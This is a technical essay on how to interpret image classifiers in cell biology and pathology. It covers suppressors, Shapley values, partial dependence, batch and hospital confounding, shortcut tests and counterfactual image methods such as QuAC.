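The statistical association property has its own weakness because it considers one input at a time. Suppose a cell is treated if two proteins are both abundant or both scarce, and untreated if only one is abundant. Each protein is then independent of the treatment, although the two together determine it. Taken literally, the property means that neither protein can count as important. Haufe and colleagues say that explanation methods should help discover interactions between genes, but a test of single inputs could rule out the genes involved.

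### A correction for non-linear classifiers

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the pattern to deep networks. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around a chosen image, as LIME does. It then weights the training images by their similarity to that image and computes how each input feature varies with the linear model's output across them. It uses this output instead of the true labels because a pattern computed from the labels would describe the task rather than the classifier.

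Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), using x₃ to remove d from the other two inputs. This makes x₃ a suppressor, an input that improves prediction although it is unrelated to the label. Around any point, the linear model that approximates the classifier usually gives x₃ a nonzero weight, w₃. But x₃ has zero covariance with the linear model's output, because that covariance is the variance of d multiplied by w₁ − w₂ + w₃, and the weights always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0.

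This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting by similarity makes the inputs nearly uncorrelated, and the method returns something close to the original weights. The neighbourhood therefore must be wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough for a linear model to fit.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial images with block shapes hidden in noise, where they knew which pixels belonged to the shapes. It located the shapes better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But with moving shapes and spatially correlated noise, which creates suppressor pixels, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge detectors, which don't use the classifier at all.

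PatternLocal's results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The main measure was the distance between the highlighted area and the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower is better. Over all regions, PatternLocal scored 0.166, against 0.171 for LIME and 0.101 for integrated gradients. Over only the regions with importance above 0.9, PatternLocal scored best, at 0.102, against 0.196 for LIME and 0.166 for integrated gradients. Even then, about 83 per cent of the importance it assigned lay outside the lesions.

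Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both data sets, but the scan results do not support this. They also tuned the adjustable methods on separate images whose correct answers they knew, but a laboratory with real cells has no such answers.

### True to the model or true to the data

One reply to these criticisms is that the attributions are correct, because the classifier does use the background and a method that explains the classifier ought to report that. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right method depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the process that produced the data.

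They compare two versions of Shapley values, on which SHAP is based. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the classifier's expected output when that input becomes known, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The versions differ in how they fill in the unknown inputs. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known ones, even if the resulting combination never occurs. The observational version draws them from cases that match the known inputs, which preserves the correlations between inputs.

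An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know how the model uses their features. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan data to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by the interventional and observational versions, and set up to ten features to their average values in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The observational version can credit features that the model does not use. It gave body mass index some importance in a model of five-year mortality that did not have it as an input, because body mass index correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

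In biology, spreading credit in this way can be useful. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. However, the genes caused the response in this simulation, and the inputs included all the causes, so the best prediction required no suppressor.

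When a suppressor is present, the observational version does not meet Haufe and colleagues' standard for being true to the data. For the image with the bright cell and the dark background, the interventional values are 0.70 for the cell and 0.71 for the background, and the observational values are 1.02 and 0.39. The observational version gives the background less credit but still gives it some, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues showed in general. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions controversial.

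Of the four claims, this defence supports only the model claim. Brightening an image's background without changing the cell lowers the "treated" score, as the attribution indicates. But the drug does not affect the background, and the background does not kill cells. The subtraction does make the score a better readout, raising its correlation with the target from 0.75 to 0.88, but the measurement claim remains unsupported because the attribution does not show whether the classifier uses the background to remove noise or to exploit an artefact.

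That ambiguity matters even to someone who only wants to audit the model. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be favouring one sex, or it may be correcting another input for an irrelevant difference between the sexes. An auditor would judge these cases differently but cannot tell them apart from the weight alone.

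The model claim also depends on where the change is made. In another of their examples, input 1 equals the target minus input 2, and the classifier adds the two inputs to recover the target. Input 2 could be a reading of the condensation on a plate's lid, which dims the image of the cell. Editing the reading in the data file changes the classifier's output, but adding real condensation does not, because the cell's brightness falls by as much as the reading rises. The classifier uses the reading to cancel out the dimming.

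### When a partial dependence curve is a causal effect

Some researchers go further and read a cause claim from a model's curves. A partial dependence curve shows how the model's average output changes with one input. To compute it, a program sets that input to a chosen value in every sample, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the outputs:

partial dependence at x = average over samples i of model(x, other inputs of sample i)

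Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that this is the same formula Pearl uses to adjust for common causes. It gave 0.5 for the plate in which position determined both treatment and graininess. The curve equals the causal effect of the input on the target if the model estimates the average target for each combination of inputs and the other inputs satisfy the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that none of them is a consequence of that input, and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path connects the input to the target and starts with an arrow pointing into the input, as in input ← common cause → target. Conditioning on the common cause blocks this path.

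The two-input example meets the first condition if the model is the best possible one, but it fails the second. Its graph is

background ← lamp → cell brightness ← drug

This back-door path is initially blocked because cell brightness is a common effect of the lamp and the drug. The partial dependence formula conditions on cell brightness, which opens the path. Among equally bright cells, those with a darker background are more likely to have received the drug. As background brightness rises from one standard deviation below its average to one above, the average predicted probability of treatment falls from about 67 to 33 per cent, even though the background has no effect on treatment.

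The curve for cell brightness has no causal meaning either, because the drug changes the brightness and not the reverse. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. The estimate may be good, but raising a student's grade will not change how long the student studied. In a drug screen, where the target is the treatment, no partial dependence curve for an image feature can show a causal effect on the target.

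The approach is more plausible when the inputs come before the target. Zhao and Hastie applied it to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that pollution does not affect the other recorded attributes, such as crime and distance from the city, and that these attributes account for all common causes. Curves from three kinds of model suggested that prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches a certain level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie say that the drop may still reflect an unmeasured common cause, and that such curves should not replace a randomised experiment.

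The back-door criterion is hard to meet for a classifier that predicts cell death from yesterday's image, because of two problems that more accurate prediction does not solve. If graininess makes cells round up and the rounding contributes to their death, holding rounding fixed removes part of the effect of graininess. If hidden damage causes both graininess and death, conditioning on what the image shows cannot fully block the back-door path between them.

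### What a model can reveal about the cells

Freiesleben and colleagues instead begin with a question about the world and ask whether a perfect predictor could answer it. In their five-step procedure, researchers state the question as a property of the probability distribution, check that the perfect predictor and some additional knowledge would determine the answer, find the calculation that extracts it, carry out the calculation on real data, and estimate the error.

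Suppose the question is how the probability of treatment depends on the background. The perfect classifier gives P(treated | cell, background), so the answer follows from an average:

P(treated | background) = average of P(treated | cell, background) over the cells that occur with that background

Averaging the classifier's predictions over only the cells that occur with each background gives 50 per cent for every background, which is correct. This requires knowing which cells occur with which backgrounds. The partial dependence curve averages the same classifier's predictions over all cells, including combinations of cell and background that rarely or never occur. Freiesleben and colleagues accept using such combinations to audit a model, but not to learn about the world.

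Their approach also explains part of the disagreement over suppressors. Without the background, prediction accuracy would fall from 97 to 87 per cent, so an attribution to the background is legitimate as a measure of how much it helps prediction. It is a mistake to take that attribution to mean that treated and untreated images have different backgrounds.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the procedure with data on Portuguese school students. They trained a neural network to predict mathematics grades from all the recorded attributes. Its mean squared error was 8.9, compared with 16.0 for a linear model that used only the grade in Portuguese. They then averaged the network's predictions over students with similar grades in Portuguese. The resulting curve was reliable for grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and very uncertain outside that range. Most of the uncertainty came from the network's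 errors rather than from the averaging. Their error estimate assumes that the network, averaged over possible training sets, learns the perfect predictor, an assumption nobody can test.

A causal conclusion would still need something more, such as satisfying the back-door criterion. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model in this way mainly when the target is hard to observe or lies in the future. They advise against it when researchers can compute the property more reliably by other means. The background in the plate experiment is such a property, because the laboratory already has the label of every well.

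The classifier is more useful when it has found a difference nobody has thought to measure. But then the calculation has nothing to average over, because the inputs are pixels and the question is about a property such as graininess. Someone first has to define graininess in terms of pixels, which Freiesleben and colleagues list as an open problem.

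## How batches, donors and hospitals get into the feature

Unlike a suppressor, a confounder can predict the target by itself. In laboratories it is often a batch effect, a difference between samples caused by when, where or how they were prepared or imaged. If the treated wells are along the edge of the plate, or all the patients' samples come from one hospital and the controls come from elsewhere, the batch effect correlates with the label and the classifier can learn it as its feature.

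Training does not favour a difference that comes from the drug over one that comes from the lamp. Suppose the drug enlarges the nucleus by 0.13 standard deviations, as in the earlier example. The laboratory photographs the treated cells on Monday and the untreated ones on Tuesday, when the lamp is dimmer, and this shifts brightness by 2 standard deviations. If both measurements vary normally and independently, the best classifier computes

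log(P(treated) / P(untreated)) = 0.13 × nucleus + 2 × brightness

with each input in standard deviations from the midpoint between the groups. Brightness alone gives an accuracy of 84.13 per cent, and adding the nucleus raises this to 84.19 per cent. A network that already uses brightness gains almost nothing by learning about the nucleus. If the laboratory later photographs both groups on both days, the same classifier is right about half the time.

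### A causal graph for drug screens

Moshkov, Bornholdt and colleagues (2024), in *Learning representations for image-based profiling of perturbations*, draw a causal graph for such experiments. "Phenotype" is the state of the cells, and "batch" covers the microscope, the date, the technician, the plate and the position of the well:

treatment → phenotype → image

batch → image

batch → phenotype

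batch → treatment

The last arrow is there because laboratories usually group treatments in particular positions instead of fully randomising the layout. This arrow undermines rule S1, under which a feature that depends on a randomised condition is an effect of that condition. It creates the path treatment ← batch → image, which also makes the image depend on the treatment.

Batch can also create an association between treatment and image by changing the cells themselves (treatment ← batch → phenotype → image), as with the grainy cells at the rim. This is harder to notice because the cells do differ, as a biologist with a better microscope would confirm.

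Randomising the wells ensures that their existing differences don't influence which ones are treated, but a classifier's accuracy can still be misleading. Suppose researchers randomly label half the wells "treated" but add no drug. Each well still differs slightly from the others in cell density, focus and staining. If the researchers train a network on some cells from every well and test it on other cells from the same wells, it can label nearly all the test cells correctly by recognising which well each cell came from. On new wells, it would be right half the time.

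### Phenotype and batch in the same numbers

Moshkov and colleagues measured how much networks rely on such differences. They used three public data sets made with Cell Painting, which stains several parts of the cell and records them in five colour channels. One data set covered about 1,000 compounds, another about 1,550, and the third about 200 genes that researchers had made overactive.

The researchers trained the network, with weak supervision, to identify the treatment each cell had received. They then described each cell by the 672 numbers that one of the network's intermediate layers computes for it. They combined these numbers into a profile for each treatment and looked for the treatments with the most similar profiles. If those treatments have the same mechanism of action or affect the same genetic pathway, the profiles must contain some biology, because training did not use information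 about mechanisms or pathways.

Moshkov and colleagues split the data in two ways. When they held back some cells from every well, the network did almost as well on the new cells as on the training cells. When they held back whole plates, it learned the training plates well but failed on the new ones. They place the true accuracy somewhere between the two results, because a network can raise its score on the first split by recognising plates, while unfamiliar batch effects lower its score on the second.

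After batch correction, the profiles from both networks matched treatments by mechanism about equally well. Moshkov and colleagues infer that the networks had learned similar phenotypes but different batch effects. This is plausible, though holding out plates mainly changes what the accuracy measures. A network can still learn the peculiarities of the plates it trains on.

Their batch correction, called sphering, relies on the wells that received no active treatment. These control wells should all look alike, so the method takes any large variation among them to be unwanted. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the control profiles, then

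corrected profile = Σ^(−1/2) × profile

apart from an adjustment that limits how strongly the correction acts. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 4 and 0.5 among the controls, and a drug shifts each by 1. After correction the shifts are 0.25 and 2, so the feature that varies little among the controls dominates. Sphering improved the matching by about 50 per cent on average. Two methods that need to know the batch of each sample did not do as well.

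Sphering can also remove biological signal. If control wells differ naturally in cell density and a drug works by slowing growth, sphering shrinks the drug's measured effect along with the unwanted variation. Moshkov and colleagues acknowledge that the control wells' positions may not capture every effect of the plate layout.

Networks learned more biology from treatments with strong effects. Moshkov and colleagues ranked treatments by how far the treated cells' hand-designed measurements lay from those of the controls, then trained separate networks on the weakest, middle and strongest fifths. The strongest fifth gave the best matching. They argue that when a treatment barely changes the cells, a network can reduce its error more easily by learning the batch effect.

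They then built a training set from five studies, with 488 mostly strong treatments, 8.3 million cells, 232 plates and two cell lines. A network trained on images of the same treatment from different laboratories is less likely to rely on batch effects to identify the treatment. The new network improved the average precision of the matches by 7, 8 and 23 per cent on the three data sets, compared with hand-designed measurements. On another measure, which compares the number of correct matches with chance, it improved by between 6 and 30 per cent.

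These gains do not show how well the network would perform on an unrelated experiment, because the training set included images from all three evaluation data sets. The new training set also differed from the single-study ones in the variety and strength of its treatments, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

### When the classifier uses the background

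*Grad-CAMO* (Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie, 2024) examines which part of the image a network relies on. The researchers grew liver cells in a three-dimensional gel and trained a network to distinguish six groups, one untreated and five given different doses of the drug stavudine. Each input was a small block of the image centred on one cell. The network correctly classified 85 per cent of cells from wells not used in training.

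They then applied Grad-CAM, an attribution method that maps the regions of an image that raised the score for the predicted class. Their own measure, Grad-CAMO, is the share of that map that falls on the cell in the centre:

Grad-CAMO = total of the map inside the cell's outline / total of the whole map

The average was 0.26, and only 30 per cent of cells scored above 0.25. For many of the others, the map highlighted a neighbouring cell or background where the researchers could see nothing informative.

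Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this cheating, but the maps have several possible explanations. A neighbouring cell received the same dose, so a network that uses it may still be detecting the drug's effect, though in the wrong cell. The background may be a suppressor that corrects for the lamp's brightness. The score also depends on the cell's size, because a map spread evenly over the block would score only the fraction of the block that the cell fills.

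The plate layout is a stronger reason for doubt. Each group occupied one row, with the training well in column 2 and the test well in column 3. Any effect of the row would therefore carry over to the test well, so the network could have reached its 85 per cent accuracy by detecting either the dose or the row. The cells' learned descriptions also grouped by the image's position in the well, even after batch correction.

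### Hospitals in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue. Many computer systems for this task now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of tissue images without diagnostic labels. The model turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers train a simpler classifier on the embeddings. Hospitals differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and the embeddings reflect these differences.

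de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches showing five cancer types from five centres. From the embeddings of a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre with 99.3 per cent accuracy and the cancer type with 83 per cent. The errors followed the same pattern. In more than 95 per cent of Phikon-v2's misclassified patches, the most similar patch of the wrongly predicted type came from the same centre as the patch itself, when chance would give 20 per cent.

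Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended this work into a benchmark called PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its main measure, the robustness index, looks at the patches whose embeddings lie closest to a given patch. It counts two kinds of neighbour:

robustness index = A / (A + B)

A is the number of neighbours from another centre with the same biology, and B is the number from the same centre with different biology. An index of 1 means that biology determines which patches lie close together, and 0 means that the centre does. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the 20 models in the PathoROB preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher.

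The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, the embeddings identified the hospital with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue for training.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) created this situation deliberately in *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*. They took all the normal training patches from one Dutch hospital and all the tumour ones from another, then swapped the hospitals in the test set. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tumour patch scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 by chance. Classifiers built on existing foundation models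 did well when both hospitals supplied both kinds of tissue, but their AUC fell to nearly zero on the swapped test set because they were ranking the patches by hospital.

### Attempts at correction

The usual remedy is to standardise stain colours. This helped in Zhang and colleagues' reversed test but did not solve the problem, since cutting, fixing and scanning also leave traces. Their own method uses a general-purpose language model to describe the tissue in words, leaving out colour and brightness, and converts the description into an embedding. With the hospitals reversed, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect on the Dutch images but fell on lung tumours, where it was still the only method whose AUC remained above 0.5. Some ordinary foundation models were more accurate than this method on lung tumours when the training and test patches came from the same hospitals.

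Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, changed the foundation models themselves. Fine-tuning raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and that of Phikon-v2 from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings partly matched the hospitals and did not match the presence of tumour. Afterwards they matched the tumour and not the hospital, even though none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. Accuracy on other tasks mostly improved too, but the older model Phikon still scored only 0.24 on these images.

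*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumours, found that several existing models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

No statistical correction can separate the effects of hospital and disease if the two coincide completely. If one hospital supplies all the tumours and another all the normal tissue, subtracting each hospital's average also subtracts the average difference between tumour and normal tissue. The laboratory then needs new samples in which hospital and disease don't coincide. Hospitals can also treat different kinds of patient, so some of the differences between their samples may be biological.

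### Readable but unused

A classifier that predicts the hospital from an embedding shows that the information is there. It doesn't show that a tumour classifier trained on the same embedding uses it. Suppose an embedding contains one number for the tissue and one for the hospital, and

score = 1 × tissue + 0 × hospital

Anyone can read the hospital perfectly from the embedding, yet changing it does not affect the score.

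Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, came close to this in practice. They trained classifiers on the embeddings of eight foundation models to predict survival from bowel cancer. A simple classifier could identify which of five scanners had produced an image with at least 98.6 per cent accuracy from any of the eight. The researchers left the foundation models unchanged and added a penalty to the training of the survival classifiers:

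total error = prediction error + weight × disagreement between scans of the same tissue

They tested the result on patients whose tissue section had been scanned on all five scanners and who had another section of the same tumour prepared in a different country. For six of the eight foundation models, the spread of a patient's scores fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1, relative to the overall scale of the scores. Survival predictions were about as accurate as before or better. When they used the same method to predict whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUC for one model, Virchow2, rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Too large a weight made the predictions worse.

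Scanning the same tissue section on several machines is an intervention on the scanner that leaves the tissue unchanged, so it directly tests whether the classifier's predictions depend on the scanner. Henriksen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a classifier predicted a mutation in the EGFR gene from images of lung tumours. Training on two scans of each section made the predictions 21 per cent more robust to changes of scanner, and training on six made them 34 per cent more robust.

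Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared how strongly the tissue and the hospital shape an embedding. For each patch they measured two distances: D₁ to the nearest patches of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and D₂ to the nearest patches of the other type from the same hospital. Their margin is

(D₂ − D₁) / (D₂ + D₁)

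The margin is positive when patches with the same biology are closer together. In images of lymph nodes, both the tumour and the hospital were highly readable from all 20 models, but the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. CONCH and Hibou-L were at opposite ends of this range, although the tumour was equally readable from both.

When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which tissue type increasingly coincided with hospital, the models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three data sets). The margin tended to be lower when a program could identify the hospital more accurately (rank correlation −0.94). Being able to identify the hospital is therefore a reasonable warning sign, but showing that a classifier uses the hospital requires a test that changes the hospital or breaks its link with the label.

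### Counting donors instead of cells

Cells from one donor share genes, age and medical history, and were often prepared on the same day. For a claim about people, 10,000 cells from six donors therefore count as six samples. Statisticians call the donor the unit of replication.

Suppose a laboratory compares three patients with three healthy people and has 10,000 cells in equal groups. Graininess varies among one person's cells with a standard deviation of 1, and the donors' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. The disease has no effect. The variance of each group's average is

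donor variance / number of donors + cell variance / number of cells = 0.09 / 3 + 1 / 5,000 = 0.0302

The difference between the two groups therefore has a standard error of √(2 × 0.0302) = 0.246. Treating all 10,000 cells as independent would give 0.021. If the groups happen to differ by 0.2, that difference would appear to be more than nine standard errors, when it is actually 0.8. With a million cells, the correct standard error would still be 0.245.

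A deep classifier can make the problem worse because it can learn to recognise each donor. It would then label new cells from the same six people almost perfectly, even if the disease had no effect on them. Even a test on donor averages has limited power with six donors. There are only 20 ways to choose which three are the patients, so the smallest two-sided p-value from reshuffling the donors' labels is 2/20, or 0.10.

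The right unit depends on the claim. For a drug's effect on one cell line, it may be the well, the plate or the repeated experiment, depending on what the researchers assigned to treatments and repeated independently. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had 52,311 cells but only two wells for each dose. The gene-edited neurons that Lamiable and colleagues compared came from one patient, so they can support a claim about the mutation in that patient's cells but not about patients in general. Treating half of each donor's cells removes the differences between donors from the comparison, but a laboratory still needs several donors to know whether the drug acts similarly in other people.

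### Tests for shortcuts

Researchers can split the data by source, keeping all the data from some wells, plates, donors or hospitals out of training and testing the classifier on those. For images of synapses, the source might be the neuron or the brain. If accuracy does not drop, the classifier is not merely recognising the sources it trained on. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, found that accuracy fell and became more variable when the test images no longer resembled the training images. But the split does not detect a confounder that the sources share, such as a layout used on every plate.

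**Background-only images** show the classifier only areas without cells. Accuracy above chance means that the background contains information about the label, perhaps from the lamp, the stain or a drug that glows. That information could also come from debris from dying cells, so above-chance accuracy does not prove an artefact. Chance-level accuracy rules out a usable difference in the background but not one that appears only in the cells, such as uneven staining. Removing the background from the training images isn't always an improvement. Moshkov and colleagues found that masking everything around each cell made the matching by mechanism worse, which suggests that the surroundings contained useful biological information.

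**Matched sampling.** The researchers choose test samples so that the suspected confounders are equally common under both labels. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, did this with a classifier trained on 17,587 hip X-rays. A network could identify the model of scanner from an X-ray almost perfectly, and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Information about the patient's passage through the hospital predicted fractures better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89 against 0.78. They then tested the image classifier on the same 207 fracture images with different sets of comparison images:

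| Comparison images without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

A classifier that detected broken bones should have passed the last test, because matching did not remove the fractures. Another group's fracture classifier kept an AUC of 0.99 after matching, although that group had fewer variables to match on. Badgeley and colleagues' network used X-rays reduced to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have hidden fine fractures and made the confounders easier to detect than the fractures. Matching only rules out recorded confounders, and matching on age and sex alone would have missed the problem here.

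If researchers shuffle labels among individual cells and repeat the whole analysis, accuracy should fall to chance. If it does not, the analysis has a flaw, such as the selection on test data that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described. This shuffle cannot reveal a batch effect because it also breaks the link between label and batch. Shuffling labels among whole wells or donors instead gives all cells from one source the same label. If the classifier still succeeds on new cells from those sources, it is recognising the sources.

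A negative control tests for an effect that cannot exist, such as a biological sign in a knee X-ray that the patient avoids beer. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The AUCs were 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (Medical Independent, 2025). According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, the networks could use differences between clinical sites and X-ray machines, and could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. When the researchers blocked one such shortcut, the networks learned another.

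Beer drinking is an imperfect negative control because it may correlate with sex, age or weight, which can all affect a knee. The plate experiment allows a stricter control. The laboratory can fill new plates with solvent alone and label the wells "treated" and "untreated" according to the original layout. If a network trained and tested on these plates again reaches 82 per cent, the layout is enough to explain the original result. If it stays at 50 per cent, well position is unlikely to explain that result, provided the laboratory prepared and photographed the new plates in the same way as the originals.

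## Making the feature visible and measuring it

A classifier that still works on new plates, donors and hospitals has probably found something in the cells, but its accuracy does not show what it found. The laboratory in the plate experiment could test graininess only because one of its researchers had thought of it. When nobody has a guess, researchers try to turn the learned feature into a picture that a biologist can describe, and then into a measurement that anyone can make without the classifier. Serrano and colleagues still list interpreting such features as one of the field's substantial challenges.

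### Heat maps show where but not what

A heat map colours each pixel of an image by the importance that an attribution method gives it. This works for a photograph of a cat on a sofa, because anyone can see what the highlighted region contains. But if a drug enlarges the nucleus of a cell by 2 per cent, even a perfect heat map would only mark the edge of the nucleus, in both treated and untreated cells. The enlargement would be too small to notice by eye, and a biologist could not tell whether the size, brightness or texture of the nucleus mattered.

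Lamiable and colleagues tried such maps on their own cell images and could not interpret them. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, had the same difficulty with fruit fly synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The highlighted areas were too large and varied too much between images. The researchers suspected that the maps also highlighted distractors such as the angle of the synapse or the thickness of the slice, much as attributions highlight suppressors.

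According to Funke Lab's *What's in a QuAC?*, different attribution methods gave different results for the same synapse, and some highlighted all of it. Many of these methods use the gradient, which almost vanishes when the classifier is nearly certain. If the output p comes from a sigmoid, the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Attribution maps can therefore be least informative for the clearest examples of a class.

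Vague maps are also open to confirmation bias. A pathologist who sees a highlighted nucleus can explain the highlight in whatever way she expected. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, warn that this bias can lead people to overestimate a model.

### Building a counterfactual image

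A counterfactual image is a real image altered so that the classifier assigns it to another class. Comparing it with the original removes the natural variation between cells, so a 2 per cent enlargement of the nucleus is easier to see than it would be between two different cells.

The simplest way to make such an image is to find the smallest change to the pixels that has a large effect on the classifier's output. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that this tends to produce adversarial examples, in which the change is imperceptible. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. Changing every pixel by 1 per cent of the brightness range, each in the direction that raises the sum, adds about 8.2 to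 it (16,384 × 0.05 × 0.01). If the sum is the log-odds of "treated", this can raise the probability of that label from 2 to 98 per cent, although nobody could see the difference in the image.

One remedy is to allow only changes that keep the image realistic. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) did this with a generator, a separate network that learns from real images how to translate one class into another. Adjavon and colleagues developed the approach into Quantitative Attributions with Counterfactuals (QuAC) in 2024.

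The generator takes an image of an untreated cell and alters it to look treated. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these altered images from real images of treated cells, while the generator learns to make them indistinguishable. Translating the altered image back to "untreated" must also restore the original, which discourages the generator from producing a different cell. The 2021 version used CycleGANs, each of which handles one pair of classes, so six classes required 15. QuAC uses a single StarGAN for all the classes.

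The researchers then run the classifier on the generated images and discard the failures. In 2021 they kept only images that scored at least 0.8 for the new class. But an image that passes may still contain unnecessary changes. Funke Lab's *So you’ve decided to use QuAC…* gives the example of a cell whose membrane the generator altered even though the classification did not depend on it.

To find the changes that matter, QuAC adapts ordinary attribution methods. Integrated gradients, for example, usually compares an image with a blank one. QuAC uses the generated image for the comparison instead:

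importance of a pixel = (real value − generated value) × average gradient between the two images

Where the two images agree, the importance is zero. The angle of the synapse therefore drops out if the generator has left it alone.

The program next tries many cut-off levels for importance, each of which selects a region of the image. It pastes that region of the generated image into the real one:

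hybrid = mask × generated image + (1 − mask) × real image

The mask is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, with blurred edges to avoid a visible seam. (In 2021, Eckstein and colleagues pasted the other way, from the real image into the generated one.) The best mask is small but changes the classifier's output a lot, so the program minimises

fraction of the image inside the mask − change in the output

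Each mask's score is the fraction of the image it covers minus the change it makes to the output, and lower is better. A mask that covers 5 per cent of the image and changes the output by 0.85 scores −0.80, which is better than the −0.65 for a mask that covers 30 per cent and changes the output by 0.95. The counterfactual image is the resulting hybrid, an image of a real cell with only the decisive patch replaced.

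To compare attribution methods, Eckstein and colleagues plotted the change in the classifier's output against the size of the mask and measured the area under the curve, which lies between 0 and 1. On fly synapses, their best method scored 0.79, the plain difference between the real and generated images scored 0.63, and random masks scored 0.41. Ordinary Grad-CAM, which doesn't use a comparison image, scored 0.28, so its maps were worse than random ones at finding small regions that changed the decision.

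A high score means that a small patch has a large effect on the classifier, but an adversarial patch would also score high. The CycleGANs were trained without access to the classifier, so they could not learn to exploit its weaknesses. However, discarding the images that failed to change the classification may favour patches that happen to exploit those weaknesses. Eckstein and colleagues add that this selection may bias the results, and that such generators often reproduce only part of the variety in the data. A feature that occurs mainly in images the generators fail to translate will go unnoticed.

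### Conditional generators

Lamiable and colleagues made differences visible without any classifier. Their generator draws an image from two inputs, a list of random numbers z and a condition c. The researchers keep z fixed and change c:

image 1 = G(z, untreated), image 2 = G(z, treated)

Both images are synthetic, but they appear to show the same cells in two conditions. Intermediate values of c give a gradual transition, which makes a slight difference easier to see. The group also tried to edit photographs of real cells, but the reconstructed images swapped details and moved structures inside the cells.

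They treated each difference that they saw as a hypothesis, and checked several of them on real images.

| Comparison | What changed in the generated images | Check on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Blood smears without and with a malaria infection too slight to see | More pale cells and more cells with spiky edges, but less debris from staining | Networks trained to recognise pale and spiky cells found slightly more of both |
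| Neurons with a Parkinson's mutation and with the mutation repaired | More dopamine neurons with longer branches, and fewer undeveloped cells | A 10 per cent difference in the ratio of neurons to other cells, and longer branches |
| Untreated cells and cells given very low doses of drugs | Fewer cells, with a smaller or larger cytoplasm depending on the drug | Standard measurements of cytoplasm area agreed |

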